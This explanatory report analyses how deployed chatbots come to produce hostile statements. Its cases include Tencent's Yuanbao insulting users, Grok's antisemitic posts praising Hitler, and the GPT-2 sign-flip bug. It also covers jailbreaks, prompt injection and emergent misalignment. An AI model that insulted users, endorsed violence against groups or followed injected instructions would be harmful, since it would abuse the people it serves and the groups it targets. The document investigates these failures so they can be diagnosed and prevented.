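# Hostile statements by deployed chatbots and service robots: malfunction, jailbreak or misalignment

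## How a deployed chatbot or robot produces a sentence

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. A service robot is a machine that works among people, for instance by greeting hotel guests or carrying plates. Companies now put both in front of the public, and both occasionally produce hostile statements. A hostile statement is output that insults people, threatens them or wishes them harm, or that endorses violence against a group or against humanity, whatever the cause. There are usually three competing explanations. A component may have malfunctioned, meaning that it departed from its intended design. A user may have jailbroken the system by giving it input meant to make it break its own rules. Or the system's model may be misaligned, meaning that training left it with a lasting disposition to pursue or favour what its developers did not intend. Two other causes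 get less attention. The company that runs the system may have instructed it to be hostile, or hostility may have built up over a long conversation without anyone trying to provoke it.

Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how a chatbot produces a reply. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The developer trains the model, and the operator puts it into a product and serves it to users. One company can be both. The terms also vary. OpenAI uses "developer" in its documents for the customer who builds a product on its models, whom this report calls the operator.

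### What reaches the model

When a customer types into a shop's chat window that her refund is two weeks late and the service is a joke, the operator's software combines her message with other material. The result is the context, which is everything the model reads before it writes a reply. Her complaint may be a small part of it.

The system prompt, which usually comes first, is text from the operator that sets the model's role and rules, such as the name of the shop, the tone to take and the topics to avoid. The model's developer can place its own text above the operator's, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, reserves a level of authority for such messages. Customers typically see neither. Stored memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions, may come next. The operator's software selects what to keep, but most of the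 content comes from the user's words. Retrieved pages follow, and may include the order record, the refund policy or something from the open web. The operator picks the search tool, but a third party may have written the page.

The model's input also includes earlier turns of the conversation, both the customer's and the model's. According to OpenAI, a company building on its models can insert "assistant" turns that the model never generated, and ChatGPT trims the history of very long conversations to the newest and most relevant parts, possibly without the user knowing. A screenshot of a chat can therefore be a poor record of the model's input.

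Developers train their models to rank these sources when they conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a common order, from highest priority to lowest: system prompt, user, conversation history, and the output of tools such as a web search. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions inside an email or a search result as information, not as commands. But nothing in the software enforces the ranking. The model receives all of this text as one long sequence, and any part can affect any word of the reply. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give too much weight to a user's unsafe request and follow it despite the operator's constraint.

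### What the model learned from text

A model that predicts text well has to predict unpleasant text well. It must assign a high score to an insult when predicting the next line of a forum quarrel, and to a threat against humans when continuing a story about a robot uprising. Developers can filter and weight the text used in this first stage of training, called pretraining. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, notes that OpenAI trained GPT-3, one of its early models, on Wikipedia up to six times more than on other datasets because the company considered Wikipedia higher in quality. Still, every general-purpose chatbot has insults in its training data, and a model without them would be bad at recognising an insult.

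Researchers often describe what a model learns in pretraining in terms of personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and habits of style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Identifying the speaker makes the next sentence easier to predict, so training a model to predict text encourages it to represent speakers as well as words. Marks and colleagues built on this idea in a hypothesis called the Persona Selection Model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

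That later stage is post-training. Developers write down the conduct they want, human reviewers or other AI systems rate replies against it, and the training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The customer's complaint now makes an apology far more likely than a retort. Researchers can partly test how much of what the model learned in pretraining survives this stage. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to particular traits early in pretraining and applied them to the finished assistant. The directions still steered the same traits. Post-training had weakened some of them but had not replaced them with new ones.

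An experiment provides more direct evidence that stories about AI can affect how a model behaves as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on varying amounts of text about AI behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI led to a notable increase in misaligned behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The models were small by commercial standards and the added documents were synthetic, so the percentages do not transfer to a shop's chatbot.

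Training probably does more than select a persona already learned in pretraining. *Story Imprinting* describes models trained further only on third-person stories about human characters. The Assistant still picked up the characters' traits, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. Pretraining is unlikely to have contained a ready-made persona with that quirk, so traits seem able to pass from one character to another.

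Post-training can also fail to produce the intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach unwanted behaviour, that no training process covers every situation users create, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to broadly harmful behaviour, is a striking example.

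### From scores to words

At each step of its reply the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Software converts the scores into probabilities and then, in most chatbots, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling. The chosen token joins the context and the cycle starts again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, give the standard conversion:

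p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p(i) is the probability of token i, z_i is its score, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting outside the model. At T = 1 the software uses the probabilities as the model learned them. A lower T concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a higher T shifts it towards less likely ones.

Suppose that, after the complaint about the refund, the token that begins an apology has the top score, 20, and a token that begins an insult has 12. The denominator is the same for both, so it cancels, and the odds of the insult against the apology are exp((12 − 20) / T). At T = 1 that is exp(−8), or about 0.0003, which is roughly one insult for every 3,000 apologies. At T = 1.5 it is exp(−5.33), or about 0.005, roughly one for every 200. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 therefore makes the insult about fourteen times as likely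 relative to the apology, with no change to the model or its scores. At T = 0.5 the odds fall to around one in nine million.

These odds are relative to the top token. The overall probability of an insult also depends on how many other tokens share the total. Hydari and Iqbal work through a small but complete example in which a support agent has four possible next steps, and denying the customer's request has the lowest score. The probability of denial is 0.1% at T = 0.5, 1.9% at T = 1 and 7.9% at T = 2.

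An unlikely token can affect the rest of the reply. Once the reply has begun with an insult, the insult is part of the context, and the model scores the next token as a continuation of a rude text. The training data contain many such texts, and they usually stay rude after the first insult, so further rudeness becomes more likely. Post-training may or may not pull the reply back towards an apology.

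Many systems limit this risk by discarding the least probable tokens before drawing one. One method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95%. The insult in the example would rarely remain among them. If a hostile reply appears under that setting, chance is a weak explanation, and something in the context or the model has probably made the hostile words more likely.

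The developer determines the scores, because it made the model. Whoever runs the serving software sets the temperature and the cut-off, and developers that sell access to a model often leave these settings to the operator. The scores are not random if the context and computing conditions are fixed. In a busy service, however, details such as which other requests the computers process in the same batch can shift the probabilities slightly, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, so even an exact copy of the customer's conversation may not produce the same reply.

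### Filters, voices and motors

The finished text may still have to pass an output filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces certain replies. Developers and operators can each add one. A filter does not change the model, so a model that produces threats every day can seem civil to customers until the filter fails and they see what it wrote. Snoswell lists filters as one of four ways to shape a chatbot's behaviour, along with pretraining data, fine-tuning and the system prompt. He thinks the published system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was probably a key factor in its pro-Nazi posts of 2025.

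In a talking robot, speech recognition software turns the customer's speech into text and can make mistakes. Speech synthesis software then reads the reply aloud, in a voice and at a volume that the manufacturer or operator chose. Simpler robots have no language model and play recorded phrases. Separate software often controls the robot's motion, using sensor readings, stored movements or commands from a remote operator. In a robot of that design, a violent swing of the arm and a violent sentence can have unrelated causes, even if they occur in the same minute and bystanders take them for one outburst.

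### What counts as a hostile statement

The definition at the start concerns output. It does not assume that the machine is angry or that anyone intended the hostility, and it leaves the cause open, which is necessary for investigating it. The definition needs limits, because plenty of harsh text is harmless or even useful.

A chatbot's refusal is not hostile, even though a customer who is denied a refund may be furious. Quoted abuse is not hostile either, as long as the reply treats it as a quotation. In a pair of examples in the *Model Spec*, a user asks for a sample of extremist propaganda and an explanation of the harm it does. The acceptable reply labels the slogan as propaganda and explains why it dehumanises people, while the unacceptable one repeats the same slogan and says only that it was common at the time.

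A requested villain's speech is also outside the definition. Anthropic lets operators switch on depictions of violence for fiction, though Claude may hold back if, for example, the user appears to be a minor. An invited insult belongs in the same class. OpenAI bars gratuitous abuse by default but would have its model comply when a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast. (The company revised the document in August 2026. The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list concern teenagers, false premises and candour about capabilities, not abuse.)

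The hard cases come from people who use fiction to get round the rules. A user may ask for a story in which an AI explains why humanity deserves to die, intending to post the result as the chatbot's opinion. Checking whose voice the words are in and whom they target settles most of these cases. A murderer in a story may threaten another character, but if the reply drops the story and threatens the user, it is a hostile statement. A threat against a real, named neighbour is still a threat when a fictional character makes it. Some cases will stay ambiguous, and even an ordinary case is impossible to classify from a screenshot that omits the user's request.

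### Why one event can carry several labels

The labels malfunction, jailbreak and misalignment describe different aspects of an event, so they are not rival explanations. Calling an event a malfunction is a claim about where the system departed from its design. Calling it a jailbreak is a claim about who triggered the output and for what purpose. Calling it misalignment is a claim about what the trained model is disposed to do in this and other conversations.

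A malfunction, a jailbreak and misalignment can all contribute to the same hostile statement. Suppose a shop installs an update that silently disables its chatbot's output filter. A teenager then pastes in a prompt designed to make the chatbot abandon its rules. Because of a flaw in its post-training, the model already has a tendency towards contempt for people, which the filter used to catch, and it answers with a threat. Repairing the filter might have stopped this threat from reaching anyone, but it would not have removed the model's tendency towards contempt.

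Published taxonomies overlap in a similar way. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) separates attacks by the source of the text. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction tries to override the system's safety rules, while in a prompt injection, text from a tool, such as a retrieved web page, overrides what the user asked for. OpenAI sorts risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. It puts malicious instructions hidden in a website under misaligned goals because the assistant ends up pursuing the wrong objective. If one account of an incident cites "prompt injection" and another cites "misaligned goals", both may be correctly describing the same reply.

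Stopping at the first label that fits is risky in practice. A company may be right that a user jailbroke its chatbot into making a threat, but the model might still make the same threat without a jailbreak, even to a customer asking for a refund.

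## Malfunctions and rare outputs

A malfunction is a departure from the intended design in some component, such as the serving code, the sampling step, a retrieval tool or a sensor. Companies often use that word, or a softer one such as "anomaly" or "glitch", for both component faults and rare outputs. Engineers can find and repair a component fault. A rare output occurs when every component works as built, but random sampling selects words that the model gave a very low probability. The difference matters when judging a company's apology, because repairing a fault should end the hostility, while a rare output will recur at the rate implied by the model's probabilities.

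### Yuanbao's insults

In early January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese technology company Tencent, to fix the code for an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. According to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026), Yuanbao called the request "stupid", told the user to "get lost" and added, "If you want an emoji feature, go use a plugin yourself." Li's *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (2026) translates a longer reply in which the chatbot called the user annoying and accused him of wasting other people's time every day.

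The user, who went by Jianghan, complained on the social platform RedNote on Friday 2 January. He reported two insults within two hours and shared screenshots and a screen recording, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there*. He said his messages contained no prohibited or sensitive language. Zhitongcaijing (2026), a financial news service, adds that he denied using special characters, which some jailbreaks rely on. This is better evidence than accompanies most such complaints, because a recording is harder to fake than a screenshot. But a recording of a chat window doesn't show the system prompt or anything else the operator's software added to the context. The original post had disappeared by Monday morning. It is also unclear how many people were affected, because TechNode attributed the recordings to "multiple users", while the other reports mention only Jianghan.

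Tencent apologised under the post on Saturday. It said that it had checked its logs, that the user had done nothing to cause the replies, and that no human had written them. It called the episode a low-probability abnormal output and promised an internal investigation and "optimisation". In December, Zhitongcaijing reports, Yuanbao's replies on social media had already been so personable that people suspected Tencent's staff of writing them, and the company had insisted that the model alone produced everything labelled as AI content.

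A second case followed in February, on the eve of the Lunar New Year. According to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image with a greeting and gave about five commands because he disliked the results. He too said that he had used no prohibited words. The text in the early images was normal, but in the last one Yuanbao replaced a wish for a happy new year and a smooth career with an obscenity about his mother. Tencent blamed abnormal output during a multi-turn conversation and said that it had urgently corrected the problem.

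If Tencent read its logs correctly, they rule out an employee's prank and a user's provocation, but they do not explain why the model gave an insult enough probability to appear. Tencent did not describe the full context, which might have included a rude comment in the code that Jianghan pasted in. It also did not say which model was answering, although Yuanbao had offered DeepSeek's R1 alongside Tencent's own Hunyuan since the previous year. An analyst quoted by Li guessed that the training data contained offensive language from programmers' notes. That is plausible, but it would explain only how the model could write such a sentence, as any general-purpose chatbot can, and not why it wrote one in answer to a question about emoji.

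Tencent's two explanations are also hard to reconcile. An urgent correction implies that the company found something specific to correct, which it could not have done if the outputs were pure chance. Tencent did not say what it had changed. Both users had been asking for one revision after another, and hostility can build up over such a conversation. The February statement gives some support to this explanation.

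### How often a rare output appears

Suppose that a chatbot produces one hostile reply in every ten million, and that it sends 50 million replies a day. The expected number of hostile replies is

50,000,000 × (1 / 10,000,000) = 5 per day

or about 1,800 a year. If each goes to a different person, five users a day see one. The figures are illustrative, since Tencent has given neither of them for Yuanbao, but tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day, so the scale is realistic. On these numbers the chatbot is civil 99.99999% of the time and still supplies enough material for a new scandal every morning.

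Ordinary testing would miss the problem. If one reply in ten million is hostile, a developer that samples 10,000 replies before launch has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in ten million, it would need around 30 million replies with no hostile ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases, so a developer can extrapolate from a modest test to a much larger volume of use. Their forecasts remained accurate for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they studied included help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, so it is an open question whether the method works as well for insults.

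Their approach also draws attention to how unevenly the risk may be spread, which an average rate hides. A rate of one in ten million could mean that every request carries the same tiny risk. The rate would be the same if one request in a million put the model in a state where it insults the user 10% of the time and all other requests were safe.

Jianghan's two insults in two hours are hard to reconcile with a risk spread evenly across all replies. If he received 50 replies in that time, each with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of being hostile, the chance that two were hostile is about one in 80 billion (1,225 pairs of replies, each with a one-in-100-trillion chance). The press hears only about the strangest cases, so the calculation should include everyone who might have complained. If a million users had such a session every day, one of them would see a pair of insults about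 once in 220 years.

A higher rate would make the pair less surprising. At one hostile reply in 100,000, a pair would occur somewhere about every eight days. But the service would also produce 500 hostile replies a day, and according to The Star's January report, nobody had previously reported an insult from Yuanbao. Perhaps most people who receive one never post about it, though it seems unlikely that so many would go unreported.

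The simpler explanation is that something in Jianghan's conversation made hostility far more likely than usual. If each reply had a 10% chance of containing an insult, 50 replies would contain about five, and two would be unremarkable. If both insults came in the same chat, the first would also have stayed in the context and made the second more likely. Tencent's description could therefore be accurate on average across all conversations but quite wrong about this one.

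A rare output can arguably be called a malfunction. Tencent's assistant is supposed to be polite, so if it tells a customer to get lost, it has failed in the ordinary sense of the word. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term in its entry *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction*. The entry's AI-generated reasoning equates the "model anomaly" that Tencent confirmed with a malfunction, and cites no broken component.

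Such a broad use of "malfunction" covers every output a company dislikes, including those of a model with a lasting hostile disposition, so it no longer separates one cause from another. It also suggests that a repair is available. In a true rare output, the sampling software worked as designed, and the hostile words came from probabilities that the model had learned. The developer can still train the model further, lower the temperature, discard unlikely tokens or add a filter, but these steps change the design, whereas a repair restores it. The broad use would be more defensible if a company had set a limit in advance, such as one hostile reply in a billion, and then found that its model exceeded it. Tencent mentioned no such limit. "Rare output" is the better term, but a company should apply it only after looking for a component fault and an unusual context, because the term alone describes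 the event as unusual without explaining it.

### Faults that engineers traced

On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began sending users text that made no sense. According to the status log, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024), the company identified the problem seven minutes after announcing an investigation and declared the service normal about seven and a half hours after that. In its write-up, OpenAI traced the gibberish to an update meant to improve the user's experience. A language model represents pieces of text, called tokens, as numbers, and the update introduced a bug in the step that picks those numbers. On certain configurations of graphics processors, the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic returned wrong results, so the model picked slightly wrong numbers. Because neighbouring numbers generally stand for unrelated pieces of text, a slightly wrong number can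 produce a completely wrong word.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is much more detailed and describes faults that took far longer to find. Users of the company's chatbot Claude began complaining of poor answers in early August 2025, and the company eventually found three overlapping bugs.

The first sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. After a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first message, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

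The second bug was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the reply. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic had seen a version of this in December 2024, when parts of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision ranked different tokens as most probable, and it had added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The symptoms also changed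 depending on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's standard evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also restricted which conversations engineers could read. The delay is a reason for caution about the Yuanbao case. Tencent finished checking its logs within about a day, and a check that quick can establish who typed what but might easily miss an intermittent fault in the serving code.

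On 19 August 2026, some users of Grok Lite began reporting that it had sent them strings of unrelated words. One had asked for a PDF and got several paragraphs beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Grok accounts on the social network X seemed unaffected. Grok's account on X called the episode a "rare temporary generation glitch", pointed out that the official status page showed no incidents, and advised people to start a fresh chat. Some users said the gibberish continued after several refreshes.

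That explanation deserves less weight than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* notes that it came from the chatbot's account, and a chatbot has no special insight into its own faults. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, reports that TechCrunch could not reproduce the problem and that xAI did not answer its request for comment. A component fault is the most likely cause because the symptoms resemble those of 2024, but xAI has not identified one in any of these accounts. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users*, describes this event with the same word used for Yuanbao's insults, "malfunction", although the two events have little in common.

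### Why broken serving code produces nonsense

A fluent insult requires a series of word choices that fit one another, the grammar and the person being insulted. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Software that picked tokens at random from that list would produce any particular ten-token sentence about once in 10^47 attempts. There are many possible insults, but far too few to make a random one likely. Real faults are usually milder than random picking, and much of the text around a wrong token may be fine. But an arithmetic error is as likely to produce "planets" or "cheese" as a rude word.

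Raising the temperature too far has a similar effect. It makes all unlikely tokens more probable, not just the rude ones, so the text tends to become incoherent before it becomes reliably abusive.

Yuanbao's replies were coherent. The remark about using a plugin was a rude but relevant answer to a request about an emoji feature, so the model was evidently processing the request correctly. In the New Year image, the obscenity appeared exactly where the greeting should have been, which scrambled token numbers cannot cause. The hostile wording must have come from patterns the model had learned, whatever triggered them at that moment.

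Top-p sampling makes chance look like an even weaker explanation. Anthropic typically sets the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999, which would almost always exclude an opening word with a probability of one in ten million. Whether Tencent uses a similar setting is unknown. If it does, the first word of each insult must have been reasonably probable when the software drew it.

A component elsewhere in the system could still be at fault. A sampling fault could put one wrong word at the start of a reply, and a model that is working correctly might continue in the same tone. Faults that occur before the model computes its scores are a more serious exception. If a retrieval tool fetches an abusive page, or faulty code loads the wrong system prompt, the model will write fluent text from bad input. xAI claimed a fault of this type when it blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on "deprecated code"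 in an update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A broken output filter can also let through hostile text that the model was already writing. Gibberish is therefore fairly strong evidence of a fault in the serving code, while a fluent insult points to something the model learned but does not show what triggered it.

### A sign error that trained a bad model

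A malfunction can also occur during training, and then the distinction between a broken component and a learned disposition no longer holds. In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a style that people liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes their three-step method.

1. GPT-2 writes four continuations of a passage, and a human rater picks the best. In one task the raters were to favour "positive and happy" text.
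2. The researchers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any continuation a score, r. A high r means that raters would probably like it. About 5,000 comparisons were enough.
3. GPT-2 writes many more continuations, and the training software adjusts its parameters to increase a quantity R:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave to it, and β sets the weight of the second term. This term is called the KL penalty, after a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It lowers the reward for text to which the original model would have given a low probability. Without it, the model could learn to produce incoherent text that happens to score well.

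One day a programmer reorganised the code and introduced a bug. As OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains, it flipped the sign of the reward and, at the same time, the sign of the KL penalty. The company's account is brief, and the algebra makes most sense if "the reward" means the whole of R. Flipping that alone would give

−R = −r + β log(π / ρ)

Training would then favour text that raters disliked and also text unlike normal English. The result would have been gibberish, which is what OpenAI says such a mistake usually produces. But the penalty inside R had changed sign as well, so the software was actually maximising

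−(r + β log(π / ρ)) = −r − β log(π / ρ)

The two errors cancelled out for the penalty, so only the raters' preferences were reversed. Training still encouraged GPT-2 to write natural English, but it now rewarded the text that people liked least.

Ziegler and colleagues show that the best possible result of the intended training gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r / β). If β is 0.5 and the original model gave equal probability to two continuations, one with r = 1 and the other with r = −1, correct training would make the better one exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as the worse one. Reversing the sign of r would instead make the worse one about 55 times as likely as the better one.

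OpenAI had told its raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. Because the reward was reversed, such text earned the highest reward, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The more consistently the raters followed their instructions, the more strongly the training reinforced explicit text. The researchers were asleep while the training ran and discovered the problem only when it had finished. OpenAI later suggested giving every rater a way to halt a training run, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to stop the assembly line.

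The output in this case was obscene, not hostile. If the instructions had singled out insults for the lowest scores, the same bug would presumably have trained a model to insult people. That model would have done so consistently on any correctly working computer, and an engineer would have found no fault in the serving code. Correcting the sign afterward would not have fixed the model, because it would already have learned the behavior. Anthropic could undo its faults by rolling back software, but OpenAI's researchers would have had to discard what their model had learned and train it again.

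## Instructions from the company that runs the system

The fourth possible cause of a hostile statement is that the model follows operator text that permits or invites hostility. An operator can make a chatbot abusive without retraining its model, by changing the text the model reads before the user's message. The operator may order abuse outright, or may ask for something that sounds harmless, such as a lively tone, and get abuse as a side effect. The mechanism is the same in both cases, though blame depends heavily on whether the operator foresaw the result.

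In principle, an investigator can test for this cause by replacing the operator's text with a neutral prompt, keeping the model, settings and user's messages the same, and sampling many replies. If the hostility largely disappears, it depended on the instructions. Usually only the operator can run this test, because outsiders have neither the full prompt nor the exact model. xAI says it ran experiments of this kind after Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, and it published some of the results.

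### Grok's posts of July 2025

Users of X can tag Grok's account in a thread and get a short public reply. Elon Musk, who owns both X and xAI, had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Over that weekend xAI added lines to Grok's published system prompt instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. An update two months earlier had already instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media (Fortune, 2025).

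Another change followed at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. In a statement that Engadget reproduced, xAI said an update to code "upstream" of the Grok account had unexpectedly brought back old instructions that were no longer meant for use. These instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts and were live for 16 hours.

During those hours, a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a flood at a Christian camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, and used a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. A user asked which 20th-century figure would be best able to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. When asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up, stripping them of rights and "camps and worse". It also called itself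 "MechaHitler", a name from the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Some of these posts endorse violence against a group and are plainly hostile.

Grok's account disowned the posts at around 6 pm Eastern time on 8 July. This was 16 hours after the update, so the timing fits xAI's explanation. The company deleted many of the posts, suspended Grok's replies that evening and removed the line about political incorrectness. On 9 July it released a new model, Grok 4, as planned before the episode.

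xAI's explanation came late on Friday 11 July. The company had run ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time to see which one the behaviour depends on, and it blamed three lines in the deprecated instructions. One described Grok as telling it like it is and being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last asked Grok to reply "just like a human", to be engaging and not to repeat information already in the original post.

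### How three ordinary lines could have this effect

None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or violence. xAI said the lines had led Grok to set aside its core values to write engaging replies, and to reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. It did not explain how, but each line's effect has a possible explanation in how language models work.

The line about offending people makes an offensive reply more likely on any subject, because it describes a type of speaker. In the text that models learn from, people who say they "tell it like it is" often go on to say something offensive.

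The line about tone is harmless when Grok is answering a question about gardening. Whoever wrote it may have wanted little more than for Grok to answer a joke with a joke and a Polish post in Polish. In a thread of neo-Nazis, however, following it means writing like a neo-Nazi. Grok's own replies also become part of the thread, so a hateful reply adds to the hateful tone that the next one is meant to reflect.

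Asking for a reply "just like a human" pulls the model away from the polite assistant persona that post-training made its default. The ban on repetition could also do harm, because if a thread already contains a hint about Jewish surnames, a reply that is not allowed to repeat the hint has to add something, and one obvious addition is to state openly what the hint implies. Grok's posts did escalate in this way, from surnames to Hitler to camps, although users' leading questions contributed at each step.

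The earlier example of the refund complaint, with a score of 20 for an apology and 12 for an insult, can show how such lines combine. Suppose that each of three lines in the system prompt raises the insult's score by 2. At a temperature of 1, the odds of an insult against an apology are then:

- with no such line, exp(12 − 20), or about 1 to 3,000
- with one line, exp(14 − 20), or about 1 to 400
- with two lines, exp(16 − 20), or about 1 to 55
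- with all three, exp(18 − 20), or about 1 to 7

Removing any one line from the full set makes insults about seven times rarer. An ablation, which removes one line at a time, would therefore make every line look responsible, although each would have done far less harm alone.

The result also depends on the model. If better post-training had left the insult with a score of 4 instead of 12, all three lines together would raise it only to 10, and the odds would be exp(−10), or about 1 to 22,000. The scores are invented, and the effects of real instructions may not simply add up. But the same prompt can be disastrous with one model and nearly harmless with another, which makes it harder to claim that a prompt was the sole cause.

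### Musk, xAI and the sceptics

On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please and be manipulated, which amounts to blaming a jailbreak. Some users were certainly baiting Grok, and the question about a 20th-century figure invited a hostile reply. But Engadget reported that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting, and the historian Angus Johnston called the manipulation story "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Musk's remark also doesn't explain the timing, since X had many trolls before 8 July. It better describes the effect of the line about tone, because a model instructed to reflect the thread is by design compliant with whoever wrote it.

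xAI's account does explain the date. The posts began after the update and stopped when xAI took Grok offline, and the ablations tied them to particular lines. All the evidence for the ablations comes from xAI, though, and the company had a new model to promote that week. It also claimed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes it. This is credible if it means that the update left the model's parameters alone. It cannot mean that the model contributed nothing. The three lines contain no antisemitism, so Grok must have drawn that from its training, from the threads or from both.

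If xAI's account is correct, a malfunction put old instructions back into the model's context. But someone had written those instructions, and the replies changed because the model followed them. The posts would presumably have been much the same if xAI had loaded the instructions on purpose.

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, doubted that a prompt alone could explain Grok's hateful replies and thought a change in training was more likely. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* he argued that a company should prevent such replies in post-training or with a separate detection model, and that relying on a line in the prompt would be like attaching an aeroplane's wings with duct tape. He was speaking before xAI named the three lines, when the only candidate he had was the published line about political incorrectness.

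His doubt about that line looks justified. xAI did not list it among the causes, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the company restored it on 15 July. The article mentions no second wave of praise for Hitler. That is only weak evidence that the line was harmless on its own, because by then xAI had also changed the model and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted.

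Another outside expert, quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, expected a real fix to require retraining and called filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids". Training was a plausible cause of the posts. Internal documents cited in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* show that xAI advised the people who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology", and Grok's training data also included posts from X. But no one has shown that a change in training reached Grok between 6 and 8 July, and a long-standing bias in the model can't by itself explain an overnight change in its behaviour.

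The most likely explanation is that the three lines triggered the posts in a model whose training had left it fairly easy to push in that direction. The evidence that the lines triggered the posts is reasonable but one-sided. The role of training is an inference that nobody has tested in public.

### What would settle the question

A decisive test would replay the threads of 8 July to the model that answered them, hundreds of times each, under several prompts: the full prompt of that day, versions that each omit one of the three lines, and a version with no operator text. A high rate of hostile replies without operator text would suggest that the model itself was responsible. Giving the same threads and the full prompt to other companies' models would show how much of the behavior was specific to Grok. It would also help to separate threads that already contained hate from those that did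 not, because the line about tone should have most of its harmful effect in threads that already contained hate.

xAI may have done some of this. It published its conclusions, but not the threads, the number of runs or the rates.

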